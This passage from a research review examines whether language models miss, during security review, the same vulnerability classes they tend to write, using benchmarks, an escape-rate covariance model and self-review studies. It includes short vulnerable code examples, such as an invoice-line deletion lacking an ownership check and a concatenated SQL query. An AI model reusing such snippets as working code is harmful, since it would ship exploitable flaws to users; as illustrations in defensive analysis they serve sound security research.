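    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoice_lines WHERE id = ?",
               [request.params["line"]])
```

The function confirms that the user owns the invoice, then deletes whichever line the request specifies. An attacker can therefore delete a line from someone else's invoice by sending that line's number with the number of their own invoice. The fix is to delete the line only if it belongs to the checked invoice. A reviewer that only looks for a permission check would pass this code. That is a plausible reason for models to miss such flaws, but Semgrep did not test whether they miss them more often than flaws where the check is absent.

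A reviewer may also fail to work out which rule the code breaks. Yang and colleagues sorted 1,353 failed attempts by cause and attributed 35% to this, more than to any other cause. For Opus 4.8, the share was 59%. One vulnerability they studied was in Gitea, a code-hosting program, and let a user with read-only access to a project download an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 reported four other genuine defects but never identified that such a user should not see the release.

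More time helped little. When Yang and colleagues gave agents an hour and $50 each for ten flaws that none had found before, 8 of the 139 attempts that ran succeeded. Revealing the software's name helped more, raising the success rate on 20 flaws from 21% to 41%. Failure to infer the rule accounted for only 5% of the remaining failures. These results suggest that knowing the product helps an agent infer its rules. But they only partly test that explanation, because the agents also recalled past vulnerabilities in the named software, and the researchers assigned poorly recorded failures to a different cause by default.

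Asking the model to write down the rule for itself made little difference to recall. The complete tool from Duarte and colleagues has the model state what each route should guarantee and then look for a request that would violate it. Adding this step cut the number of reports by a third but raised the number of flaws found only from 18 to 19. The small gain is consistent with the model either inferring the right rule anyway or lacking the information to do so. None of these studies ran the more direct test of giving reviewers the application's rules in writing and measuring how many more flaws they find.

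Models also have trouble repairing access-control flaws that are already known. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), models fixed an average of 38% of 46 such flaws in a single attempt. The study identifies inferring each application's exact policy as the next problem to solve.

### Data flows, arithmetic and timing

For injection, the usual explanation is that models lose track of data as it moves between files. In this example, the request arrives in one file and the query is in another:

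```python
# routes.py
def search(request):
    return find_invoices(request.params["memo"])

# store.py
def find_invoices(memo):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE memo LIKE '%" + memo + "%'")
```

A reviewer that reads only `store.py` does not know that `memo` comes from a user. If it assumes the text is trusted, it misses the flaw. If it assumes the text is untrusted, it raises a false alarm in any application that restricts `memo` to safe characters before calling the function.

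Semgrep blames this for Claude Code's poor results on SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and reports that the agents often failed to recognise code that made input safe. But its data consist of false alarms, not misses. Nie and colleagues found that VulnLLM-R sometimes missed use-after-free flaws in the web server Nginx when the functions involved were far apart in the program. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught them without being given all the relevant code, perhaps because they had already learned how Nginx works. Neither study moved the same flaw from one file into several to isolate the effect of distance.

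Function length does not seem to explain why models miss vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues found that models scored higher on longer C and C++ functions and that a flaw's position within a function made no clear difference.

Model reviewers may miss some vulnerabilities because they get the arithmetic wrong, but there is little evidence for this. To judge the memory allocation in "Broken by Default", a reviewer must work out how large *n* can become. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a model with 1.2 billion parameters failed to find integer overflows that required arithmetic across files, even with a larger budget, but results from a model that small are almost no evidence about current models. Wu and colleagues found numeric errors among the easier classes, but a model could get those right by flagging every unguarded multiplication. To test the arithmetic itself,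 a study could show reviewers the same line in two programs, one that limits *n* to 1,000 and one that does not.

Race conditions are difficult for a different reason, because they depend on the order of events while a program runs. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that concurrency was one of the two most common causes of misses in fine-tuned models, though it relied on a language model to sort the errors. VulnLLM-R tended to raise false alarms about race conditions instead. In one case, it reported that an attacker could replace a file after a program checked it but before the program opened it. According to Nie and colleagues, the file was probably in a protected system directory where an attacker could not do this.

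### Classes missed in review

In the table below, "often missed" means reviewers missed at least a third of the flaws, and "seldom missed" means they missed at most a quarter. "Unmeasured" means none of these studies reports recall for the class.

| Class and setting | In review | Metric | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong permission checks, whole repositories | Often missed | Recall | Duarte and colleagues: 10% for a plain agent; Semgrep's 2026 test: 11% and 14% for competing products |
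| Authorisation errors, single Java functions | Seldom missed | Recall, with many false alarms | Wu and colleagues: 91% |
| Business-logic flaws, including workflows | Often missed | Share of attempts that exploited the flaw | Yang and colleagues: 27% for the best agent with source code |
| Injection, small test programs | Seldom missed | Recall | Duarte and colleagues: 85% in Python, 100% in Java |
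| SQL injection, whole applications | Unmeasured | Precision only | Semgrep's 2025 test: 5% for Claude Code, 0% for Codex |
| Cross-site scripting, whole applications | Unmeasured, except that Codex missed at least 12 flaws | Precision only | Semgrep's 2025 test: 16% for Claude Code, 0% for Codex |
| Server-side request forgery | Unmeasured | Precision only | Semgrep's 2025 test: 12% for Claude Code, 35% for Codex |
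| Use-after-free and null-pointer flaws, whole projects | Often missed | Recall | *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*: 40% and 63% |
| Buffer errors, single C and C++ functions | Seldom missed | Recall, with many false alarms | Wu and colleagues: 86% and 85% |
| Integer overflow and other numeric errors, single C and C++ functions | Seldom missed | Recall, with many false alarms | Wu and colleagues: 89% and 87% |
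| Weak cryptography | Unmeasured | Recall for all types together | Johnson and colleagues: 98% across 11 types |
| Log injection, weak password storage, missing login limits and security headers | Unmeasured | None | None |

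## Do the classes that models write coincide with the classes they miss?

The only clear overlap is in missing permission checks. Models often leave these checks out when they write code, and they overlook most such omissions when they review a whole repository. Models also write a lot of unguarded integer arithmetic, but they seem to flag most of it when they are looking at the function that contains it. For several other classes, the data on either writing or detection are missing or disputed.

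The overlap matters because it changes how many flaws get through, even if neither the generator nor the reviewer gets any worse on average.

### The escape-rate formula

Take a coding task *x*, such as letting customers open their past invoices. Let *g*(*x*) be the chance that the generator writes a vulnerability, and *m*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses it if it is there. The chance that a flaw gets through on this task is *g*(*x*) × *m*(*x*). The escape rate is the average of that product over all tasks:

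E[*g*·*m*] = E[*g*]·E[*m*] + Cov(*g*, *m*)

E stands for an average over tasks, so the first term multiplies the average writing rate by the average miss rate. The covariance, Cov(*g*, *m*), corrects that product when the two rates vary together. It is positive if the reviewer tends to miss more vulnerabilities on the tasks where the generator writes more of them, and negative if it tends to miss fewer.

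Suppose two vulnerability classes, A and B, each account for half of the tasks. The generator writes a flaw in 10% of A tasks and 50% of B tasks. One reviewer, like the generator, is weaker on B, so it is worse at detecting flaws there, and another is worse at detecting flaws in A.

| | Generator writes a flaw | Same weak class: reviewer misses it | Opposite weak class: reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
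| Class A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Class B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Escape rate | | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The escape rate is (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.13 if the reviewer has the same weak class as the writer, and (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.05 if it has the opposite one. Multiplying the averages gives 0.09 in both cases, so the covariance is +0.04 for the first reviewer and −0.04 for the second.

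Both reviewers would miss 30% of the flaws in a benchmark with equal numbers of A and B flaws. But the generator writes flaws in 30% of tasks, and the reviewer with the same weak class as the generator misses them in 13% of tasks, or 43% of the flaws written. The other reviewer misses 17% of those flaws.

The published rates at which models write flaws differ enough between classes to allow a larger effect. Veracode found flaws in 88% of tasks for log injection, 85% for cross-site scripting, 17% for SQL injection and 13% for cryptography. A reviewer with an average miss rate of 30% across these four classes could leave very different numbers of flaws undetected. If it missed every log injection flaw, a fifth of the cross-site scripting flaws and nothing else, about 26% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. If it instead missed every cryptography flaw and a fifth of the SQL injection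 flaws, the figure would be about 4%. Real reviewers are unlikely to be this lopsided, but an average miss rate doesn't show which classes a reviewer misses.

Class averages can also hide overlap within a class. Suppose *g* and *m* are both 0.2 for the half of B tasks that state the access rule, and both 0.8 for the rest. Both still average 0.5 for class B, so a comparison by class can't detect the overlap, but the escape rate for B rises from 0.25 to 0.34. The overall escape rate becomes 0.175, and the reviewer misses 58% of the flaws.

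### Models of coincident failure

The reasoning predates language models and comes from research on redundant software, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. This works best if the programs fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why separately written programs usually don't fail independently. Let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input *x*. Two programs written separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². The average of θ(*x*)² over all inputs exceeds the square of the average failure rate by the variance of θ. The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

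*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a flight control system, where landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm air. If one of two independently written programs fails on an input, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

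A variance can't be negative, so in this model separate teams never do better than independence. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, which may make different inputs hard for each team. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, as it is for the reviewer with the opposite weak class in the two-class example.

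Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the idea to fault detection. In their model, each possible fault has some probability of being in the program and some probability of escaping a given check. Multiplying these two probabilities for each fault and adding up the results gives the expected number of faults left after the check. This is the escape-rate calculation with faults in place of tasks.

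They also proved that faults which survive one pass of a check are, on average, at least as hard to find on a second pass of the same check as the original faults were on the first. A coding agent that reviews its own work before submitting it may already have removed the easy flaws, so *g* should describe the submitted code, and a reviewer may miss a larger share of the flaws in that code than in a first draft.

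In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the formula to a model that writes code and another that checks it. Ghanem hypothesizes that the covariance is positive when the two share training data or a model family, but reports no experiment.

There is evidence that different models have difficulty with the same parts of a task when writing code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 students each wrote a version of the same missile-launch decision program. In the repeat, five coding agents, running 23 models, wrote versions in three languages. Of these, 48 passed an initial screen and were then run on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous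 parts of the specification.

Ambiguous specifications can't be the whole explanation for shared failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) chose contest-style problems because their specifications are precise. Programs by different models still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

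Both experiments compare writers of code only with other writers. A reviewer reads a finished program and judges whether it is vulnerable, so code that is hard to write correctly is not necessarily hard to check.

### The two profiles side by side

The table combines the writing and review results from the two earlier class profiles. A class counts as "coinciding" if models often write the flaw and reviewers often miss it. It counts as "not coinciding" if either is false, and "undetermined" if the evidence is inconclusive.

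| Class | Writing | Review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Rare: 17% of Veracode's tasks | Seldom missed in small test programs; no recall figure for whole applications | Not coinciding |
| Cross-site scripting | Disputed: 85% of Veracode's tasks, but SecurityWeek reports no exploitable case in 15 applications | No recall figure, though Codex missed at least 12 flaws in one test | Undetermined |
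| Authorisation, including IDOR | Common: SecurityWeek lists it among the most frequent flaws in agent-built applications | Recall of 10% to 14% for general-purpose tools in whole repositories | Coinciding in whole repositories |
| Integer overflow in allocations | Common: 67% of Blain and Noiseux's memory tasks | Recall of 87% to 89% for numeric errors in single C and C++ functions, with many false alarms | Not coinciding in single functions; undetermined in whole projects |
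| Absent security controls | Very common: no login limits or security headers in any of Ong and Vikati's 12 applications | No recall figure | Undetermined |

The authorisation verdict has the best support. In a second test of code written by models, many of the flaws that the security company DryRun found were also logic and authorisation flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. But neither DryRun's result nor Tenzai's gives a rate per opportunity. To estimate *g*, a study would have to count the functions that needed a permission check and how many of those lacked one.

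Models seldom write SQL injection, so it can't be a major shared weakness. Its effect on the covariance is still unknown and depends on whether reviewers also catch it in large applications. If they do, it is seldom written and seldom missed, like class A for the reviewer with the same weak class, and it raises the covariance. If they often miss it there, it lowers the covariance.

The abstract for the Tenzai talk at AppSec Day Israel adds protection against cross-site request forgery (in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request) to the list of security controls that agents left out. If the generator always omits a control, *g* is 1, and the escape rate for that control equals the reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer that looks only at changed lines might miss the omission nearly every time, since no changed line is wrong, while one with a checklist of standard controls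 might catch it nearly every time.

### Why the classes might coincide

One argument starts from training data. If most of the C code a model learned from allocates memory without an overflow guard, the model will treat an unguarded allocation as normal both when writing code and when reviewing it. In Ghanem's account, a model assigns a low probability of error to the patterns it tends to produce, so it tends not to flag them.

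Blain and Noiseux have evidence about the classes that models write. They told five models to follow security best practices and, specifically, to guard against integer overflow. On 50 prompts, the share of vulnerable answers fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation flaws hardly changed. The tendency to omit these guards seems ingrained. Blain and Noiseux attribute it to the scarcity of such guards in public C code, but they don't measure that scarcity.

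The evidence supports the argument's claim about review much less than its claim about writing. If an unguarded line looked normal to the models reviewing it, they should miss the flaw, but models flagged 70 of 89 solver-confirmed flaws in their own code. SQL injection also fits the argument poorly. Models' training data contains many unsafe queries, yet models usually avoid writing them and catch them in small programs.

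This may be because models also learn from text about code. Tutorials and security advisories have warned about SQL injection for decades, and a model could draw on those warnings in review even where most example code ignores them. Log injection would be a better test because models write it often, but none of the review studies measured how often reviewers catch it.

The other argument concerns unstated requirements, such as keeping invoices private. A reviewer who sees only the code and the request has no more information than the generator had. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, ambiguous clauses had a similar effect on writers, causing several agents to make mistakes at once.

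Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) illustrates the reviewer's problem. The company's researchers checked Claude Code's and Codex's IDOR reports and found that many of the false alarms concerned data that was meant to be public.

A reviewer can sometimes infer from the code a rule that the original request left out. One application had a function named `validate_project_access` that did nothing, with a comment that it would be implemented in the next version. Claude Code correctly flagged it.

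The authorisation row fits this argument, but most of the misses seem to have a different cause. Duarte and colleagues' model found far more of the flaws once it had to examine every route. Unstated rules may still explain some of the remaining misses, since failing to work out the rule was the most common cause of failure in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Models can write and miss the same class of vulnerability for different reasons. The generator may leave out a check because nobody asked for it, and the reviewer may miss the omission because it stopped reading too early. In that case, a more exhaustive search would help even if the reviewer knew no more about the application than the generator did.

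### Why they might not

A review request directs the model's attention to security, which an ordinary coding request does not. *SPLASH* (2026), which proposes a way to find flaws in generated code, assumes that a capable model has the relevant security knowledge but doesn't use it while writing code.

The method gives the model the finished program under two instructions, one to review security and one to review style. For each token, or word fragment, it compares the probabilities the model assigns under the two instructions. A token that is likely under the style instruction but unlikely under the security instruction may indicate a vulnerability.

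In principle this also works for missing code. In the invoice function, a security reviewer might expect an ownership check before the line that returns the invoice, so that line would seem unlikely even though nothing in it is wrong. But this depends on the model predicting a check there, which again depends on whether it infers that invoices are private.

Attention to security can't be the full explanation. Telling models to guard against overflow while they wrote made almost no difference to memory allocation, but they flagged most of the flaws when asked to review the finished code. Review may work better because the models have a complete program to examine, or they may flag most C code they review, safe or not.

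Checking can also be easier than writing. To make the `build_url` function safe, the generator has to block every character that could end the host name. A reviewer needs to think of only one that gets through, such as `#`.

In a large application, adding a permission check can be easier than confirming that one is missing. The generator has to add one condition to a query, while the reviewer has to make sure no other code performs the check, including middleware (code that runs before the request reaches the function).

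Semgrep's breakdown of Claude Code's IDOR reports shows how hard this was for the model it tested, Sonnet 4:

| Where the permission logic was | Correct reports |
|---|---|
| There was none | 11 of 16 |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 |
| In middleware or the framework | 0 of 18 |

These are precision figures, and a report about properly protected code is false by definition. The last two rows therefore show the agent overlooking checks that existed, not missing flaws. They do suggest why a cautious reviewer might keep quiet about a function that appears to lack a check: quite often the check is somewhere else. (The rows add up to 14 correct reports, one more than Semgrep's overall count.)

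Models may write flaws and miss them for different reasons. This explanation fits the table better than either pair of arguments, neither of which accounts for every row. Models tend to write a flaw when the ordinary way of coding something is unsafe or when nobody states the requirement. Reviewers tend to miss it when they have to read a lot of code to recognise it. Unguarded allocations are a problem for the generator but fairly easy for a reviewer to see, while permission checks are difficult for both. This explanation is based on the same few rows it explains, so it needs testing on other classes. For example, it predicts that reviewers will catch most log injection in short functions, even though models often write it.

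### Weaknesses of the comparison

The table combines results from studies that were not designed to be compared, and the result for authorisation flaws depends on the review setting. On single functions, models missed only 9% to 12% of authorisation and injection-type flaws in Java and numeric errors in C, although they also flagged many safe functions. If the miss rate *m* is nearly the same for every class, the covariance across classes is close to zero whatever the generator writes. The classes that models write and miss coincide only when the reviewer has to search a whole repository.

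The models that wrote the code also differ from the models that reviewed it. The agents that left out permission checks date from late 2025, while the reviewers that overlooked missing checks include MiniMax-2.5 and Mythos. This would matter less if all models had the same weaknesses. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical automation tasks and found the same vulnerability classes in the same places, such as server-side request forgery in web scrapers and path traversal in scripts that watch folders. The tasks explain some of this agreement, since a scraper has to fetch web addresses and a folder watcher has to handle file paths. In the larger comparison by Cotroneo and colleagues, however, path traversal was common in two models' Java code and almost absent from a third's.

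Even where the class labels match, the oracles may differ in what they count as a vulnerability. Blain and Noiseux count unguarded allocations that the rest of a program might make harmless, while the single-function benchmarks mostly use flaws that developers fixed in real projects.

Most importantly, the reviewers in the repository tests examined established open-source applications, not code that a known model had just written. Duarte and colleagues' 30 access-control flaws had all survived in public projects until someone reported them, and this selection probably favours subtle flaws. A new model-written function with no permission check may be easier to catch. The 11 correct reports out of 16 in Semgrep's simplest category are consistent with this, although they don't measure recall. The true overlap for authorisation could therefore be smaller than the table suggests, but it could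 also be larger if models have particular trouble detecting flaws they write themselves.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test would measure *g* and *m* on the same code. Ghanem outlines a protocol in which the reviewer judges three sets of programs: flawed programs written by the generator, programs with flaws from another source, and matching programs without flaws.

The main result is what Ghanem calls the coincident-failure ratio, the reviewer's miss rate on the generator's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the two-class example, with equal numbers of A and B flaws from elsewhere, the ratio is about 1.4 (0.43 ÷ 0.30) for the reviewer with the same weak class as the generator and about 0.6 for the other reviewer.

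The ratio depends on the mixture of classes in the comparison set. The generator in the example writes five B flaws for every A flaw. If the comparison set had the same proportions, the reviewer would miss 43% of its flaws too, and the ratio would be 1. Calculating the ratio separately for each class, as Ghanem recommends, would also give 1 for both classes. The classes that the model writes and misses could still coincide in both cases. A ratio within one class shows whether a model misses its own flaws more often than other flaws of that class. To find out whether the classes a model writes most often are also the ones it misses most often, researchers need the writing rate and the miss rate for each class.

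For that they would need several things that the existing studies lack in combination:

- a count of the tasks that gave the generator an opportunity to write each class of flaw, including the tasks it got right
- labels from attacks, proofs or experts, so that a language model's own blind spots don't decide what counts as a flaw
- a repaired version of every flawed program, to measure false alarms by class
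- the same reviewer, instructions and amount of surrounding code for every class
- both short functions and whole repositories, since the miss rate for permission checks differs so much between them

A study would also need about 93 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 30% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. A generator that writes SQL injection in 17% of tasks would have to attempt about 550 tasks to produce 93 such flaws. Duarte and colleagues collected a third of that number of permission-check flaws from 25 applications.

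The results would go out of date quickly. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes and keeping the test programs private so that nobody can tune a model to them.

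## Does a model recognise the vulnerabilities it wrote itself?

Models flag most of the vulnerabilities in their own code when asked to review it, and there is no good evidence that they find these harder to spot than vulnerabilities in other models' code. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiment with proven flaws gave each model only its own code, and the studies that also included other models' code mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier.

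### Five models and 89 of their own flaws

Blain and Noiseux ran their self-review experiment on an earlier round of their study, in which five models each answered 50 prompts. The Z3 solver had found a witness, an input that makes the code fail, for 90 of the 250 samples. The researchers gave each of these samples back to the model that wrote it and asked it for a security review. One request to Mistral's API timed out, leaving 89 reviews.

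| Model | Own samples with a proven flaw | Flagged as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 | 17 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 12 (67%) |
| All five | 89 | 70 (78.7%) |

The differences between the models may be due to chance, since a chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.11.

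Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the knowledge to identify these flaws but fail to apply it while writing, which they call a "generation–review asymmetry". The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true, because every sample contained a flaw and the paper describes no safe code shown for comparison. Mistral Large scored 100%, but so would any model that called every program vulnerable. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's paired test, Grok 4.3 flagged 78.4% of vulnerable functions, almost exactly the rate in this experiment, but also 56.7% of the repaired ones. If these five models behaved the same way, they would have flagged about 50 of the 89 samples even with the flaws fixed.

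The paper also doesn't describe any check that the reviewer named the right flaw. For example, one prompt asks for a C function that reads *n* integers from a file and returns them in newly allocated memory. If a reviewer complained that the function never checks whether the file holds *n* integers, but didn't mention the overflow that Z3 had found, the sample would still count as a success.

Some of the 19 misses, on the other hand, may have been reasonable judgements, because an unguarded allocation is not always exploitable.

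Blain and Noiseux contrast the 78.7% with the 55.8% of samples in which COBALT found a flaw, but the two figures come from different task sets. The 55.8% is from the later round of 500 prompts and seven models. In the round that supplied the 89 samples, the rate was 64.8%, and only 36% of samples had a solver's witness. The difference between the two percentages also has no meaning, because the 78.7% is a share of flawed samples and the 55.8% is a share of all samples.

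Within the same round, 19 of the 250 samples (7.6%) had a proven flaw that the model's own review then passed. This is the escape rate for proven flaws if developers fix everything the reviewer flags. It leaves out the 72 samples that COBALT flagged by pattern alone, which the researchers did not send back for review.

### The 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Gong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, did show models code by others as well as their own, though the models are now several generations old. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Code Llama and CodeGeeX2 each completed 121 Python tasks, each prone to a particular CWE. The researchers counted 369 of the 484 answers (76%) as vulnerable because CodeQL, the Python analyser Bandit or their human reviewers found the expected flaw.

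GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then reviewed all 484 answers. The prompt named the CWE and asked for a true-or-false verdict. In a separate test, the two models had one attempt to fix each of the 369 vulnerable answers, again with the CWE named. Code Llama and CodeGeeX2 were not used as reviewers because they often gave nonsensical replies. The table shows the results by the model that wrote the code, with each reviewer's results on its own code in bold.

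| Test | Model | GPT-3.5's code | GPT-4's code | Code Llama's code | CodeGeeX2's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | GPT-3.5 | **47.9%** | 43.0% | 43.0% | 40.5% |
| Correct verdicts | GPT-4 | 75.2% | **74.4%** | 71.9% | 76.9% |
| Successful repairs | GPT-3.5 | **30.4%** | 33.0% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Successful repairs | GPT-4 | 60.9% | **55.0%** | 63.7% | 58.9% |

Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was worse at judging its own code. GPT-3.5 did better on its own answers than on any others, and GPT-4's accuracy on its own answers was close to its average.

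Both were poor reviewers, though. A reviewer that always answered "vulnerable" would have been right 76% of the time, more often than either model, but Gong and colleagues compare the scores with the 50% that guessing would give. By their own counts, most of the errors were missed flaws, although they attribute the unreliability mainly to false positives. GPT-4 gave 123 wrong verdicts, of which at most 15 were false positives, so it must have missed at least 108 of the 369 flaws (29%). By the same reasoning, GPT-3.5 missed at least 252 (68%).

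Gong and colleagues see a blind spot in repair, because each model had its lowest success rate on its own code. They suggest that a model tends to reuse the programming patterns it learned in training and so repeats the flaw when it tries to fix it, whereas a different model would bring different patterns.

The differences are small. GPT-4 repaired 50 of its own 91 vulnerable answers, and would have repaired about 56 at the 61% rate it achieved on the other models' code. For GPT-3.5, the shortfall is three or four answers out of 92. Even if authorship made no difference, each model would have a one-in-four chance of doing worst on its own code, and there would be about a one-in-16 chance of both doing so.

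The result also changed when the models had more attempts. On 67 of the tasks, Gong and colleagues ran up to five rounds of repair, using CodeQL and Bandit to report the remaining flaws after each round. GPT-4 fixed 85.5% of the vulnerabilities in its own code and 77.4% of those in GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 fixed similar shares of both, 65.9% in its own code and 67.6% in GPT-4's.

### The Venice study

In a later study led from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) gave 100 small C tasks to Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They kept the 89 tasks for which all four models' code compiled, which gave 356 programs. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, and the static analyser Infer to look for memory errors and similar flaws. Each model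 then judged all 356 programs, including its own, without being told which model had written them.

Dolcetti and colleagues found no sign that models prefer their own code when judging correctness. Two of the four reviewers provide little evidence on this, because Gemma approved nearly every program and Llama 3 8B rejected nearly every one. The other two allow a useful comparison. The counts below, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, are the number of incorrect programs each reviewer approved.

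| Reviewer | Llama 3 70B's 31 incorrect programs | Mixtral's 39 incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24 approved (77%) | 25 approved (64%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 approved (87%) | 30 approved (77%) |

Llama 3 70B and Mixtral both approved a larger share of Llama's incorrect programs than of Mixtral's. Llama approved 77% of its own and 64% of Mixtral's, and the gap was similar when Mixtral reviewed. Llama's mistakes were harder for both models to spot, perhaps because a stronger model makes subtler ones. A study that tested only Llama as a reviewer would have wrongly concluded that it is especially bad at spotting its own mistakes.

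The security test was much smaller, with 25 flaws left after the researchers discarded Infer's false alarms and merged flaws of the same type in the same file. For each program, the reviewer answered four yes-or-no questions, one for each type of flaw Infer had found.

| Reviewer | Own flaws found | Other models' flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 of 4 | 20 of 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 4 | 1 of 21 |
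| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| All four | 11 of 25 (44%) | 32 of 75 (43%) |

The totals are almost equal, but they are weak evidence of skill, because Gemma found nearly all the flaws by answering "yes" to most questions, and only about 30% of its answers were right. With so few flaws, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

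Dolcetti and colleagues also had each model repair the incorrect programs, showing it one failed test at a time for up to six rounds. They again report no self-preference, since models were not better at fixing their own code, and the results lean towards models being worse at it. Three of the four models had their lowest success rate on their own programs, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in the 2024 study. With every pairing of author and repairer weighted equally, models fixed an average of 29% of their own incorrect programs and 38% of other models'. Differences in ability or in the difficulty of the programs can't easily explain this gap, because each model appears equally often as author and as repairer in both averages.

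For security flaws, however, models did about as well on their own code as on other models' code. They removed 33 of the 44 problems that Infer had reported in their own code (75%) and 98 of 132 in other models' code (74%). Nearly all of the remaining reports were false alarms.

Weaker self-repair would matter in practice, but it isn't evidence that models fail to recognise flaws in their own code, because the prompts in both studies stated what was wrong. A model can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out and still write a similar one in the corrected version.

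Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) did not set out to test this, but their *Security of LLM-generated Code* allows a rough comparison. They collected 81 Python programs from each of seven tools, including GPT-4o, and used GPT-4o to look for six vulnerability classes that CodeQL could not find. GPT-4o reported 60 flaws in its own programs and between 53 and 69 in each of the other tools' programs. There is no obvious sign that it was more lenient with its own code, although nobody counted how many flaws each set actually contained.

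### Knowledge that is present but inactive

Models may write flaws that they can later find because their security knowledge is present but inactive during writing. Blain and Noiseux favour this explanation, and *SPLASH* (October 2026) starts from it. Comparing a security review with a style review, as *SPLASH* does, is one way to test it.

The auditing model sees the finished program with its comments removed, and receives an instruction to fix any problems or else output the program unchanged. The researchers don't let it write anything. They run the program's own tokens through the model and record how probable each one is. For the token *c* at position *t*, the "audit pressure" is

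*d*ₜ = log *p*(*c*ₜ | style review) − log *p*(*c*ₜ | security review)

where both probabilities also depend on the program and the tokens before position *t*. A positive value means that the security instruction makes the model less likely to copy the token. Subtracting the two removes whatever makes a token unlikely in any review, such as an odd variable name.

In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote a calculator that passes the user's text to Python's `eval`, which executes whatever code it receives. Under the style instruction, the auditing model gave a probability of 51% to the token that follows `eval(` in the program. Under the security instruction, it gave that token less than 1% and gave 74% to `ast`, the start of a safer way to parse the input. The audit pressure on the token is therefore at least ln(0.51 ÷ 0.01), or about 3.9.

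Each statement's score is the sum of the positive values within it, and a program takes the score of its highest-scoring statement. The method can therefore point to a suspicious line or choose the safest of several programs.

The test used 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks, with attacks establishing which programs were insecure. When a model's working answers included both secure and insecure programs, the method chose a secure one 74% of the time with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the auditor, compared with 54% for random choice. In insecure programs, the vulnerable statement had the highest score 58% of the time, compared with 9% for a random order.

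The 11 open models also audited their own code, and on average they ranked the vulnerable statement first in 51% of their insecure programs. Ranking statements by how uncertain the model had been while writing them put the vulnerable one first in only 6%. Both rankings use the same model and code, and only the instruction differs. This supports the "inactive knowledge" view better than the 89 reviews in "Broken by Default" do, because a model can't raise its score here by flagging everything.

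However, static analysers helped to identify the vulnerable statements, so the test includes few flaws caused by missing checks. Its results are mainly evidence about flaws that are visible in the code.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was both the main auditor and one of the generators. It chose a secure program in 72% of cases when auditing its own code and in 74.5% when auditing other models' code. The first figure comes from only 87 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. It located the vulnerable statement in 61% of its own insecure programs, slightly above its average of 59% for the open models' code.

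Weaker models often chose worse among their own programs than this auditor did. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B picked a secure program 50% of the time, against 84% for the auditor. The likely reason is that the auditor is more capable, since it has about 20 times as many parameters. But Llama-3.1-8B, also much smaller, located the vulnerable statement in its own programs more often than the auditor did, at 60% against 45%.

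Ranking programs is also easier than judging a single one. On a smaller sample, the researchers set the threshold so that each method wrongly flagged 12% of secure programs. Audit pressure then caught only 32% of the insecure ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly to name vulnerable lines, caught 21%. So a model may have enough security knowledge to pick the safest of six answers but still fail to flag an insecure one when it is the only answer in a pull request.

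*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined the internal activity of code models and found that it often reflects a security flaw while the model is writing it, yet the model writes the insecure code anyway. If so, the information is available during writing but has too little influence on the output, and an instruction to think about security may not be enough to change that.

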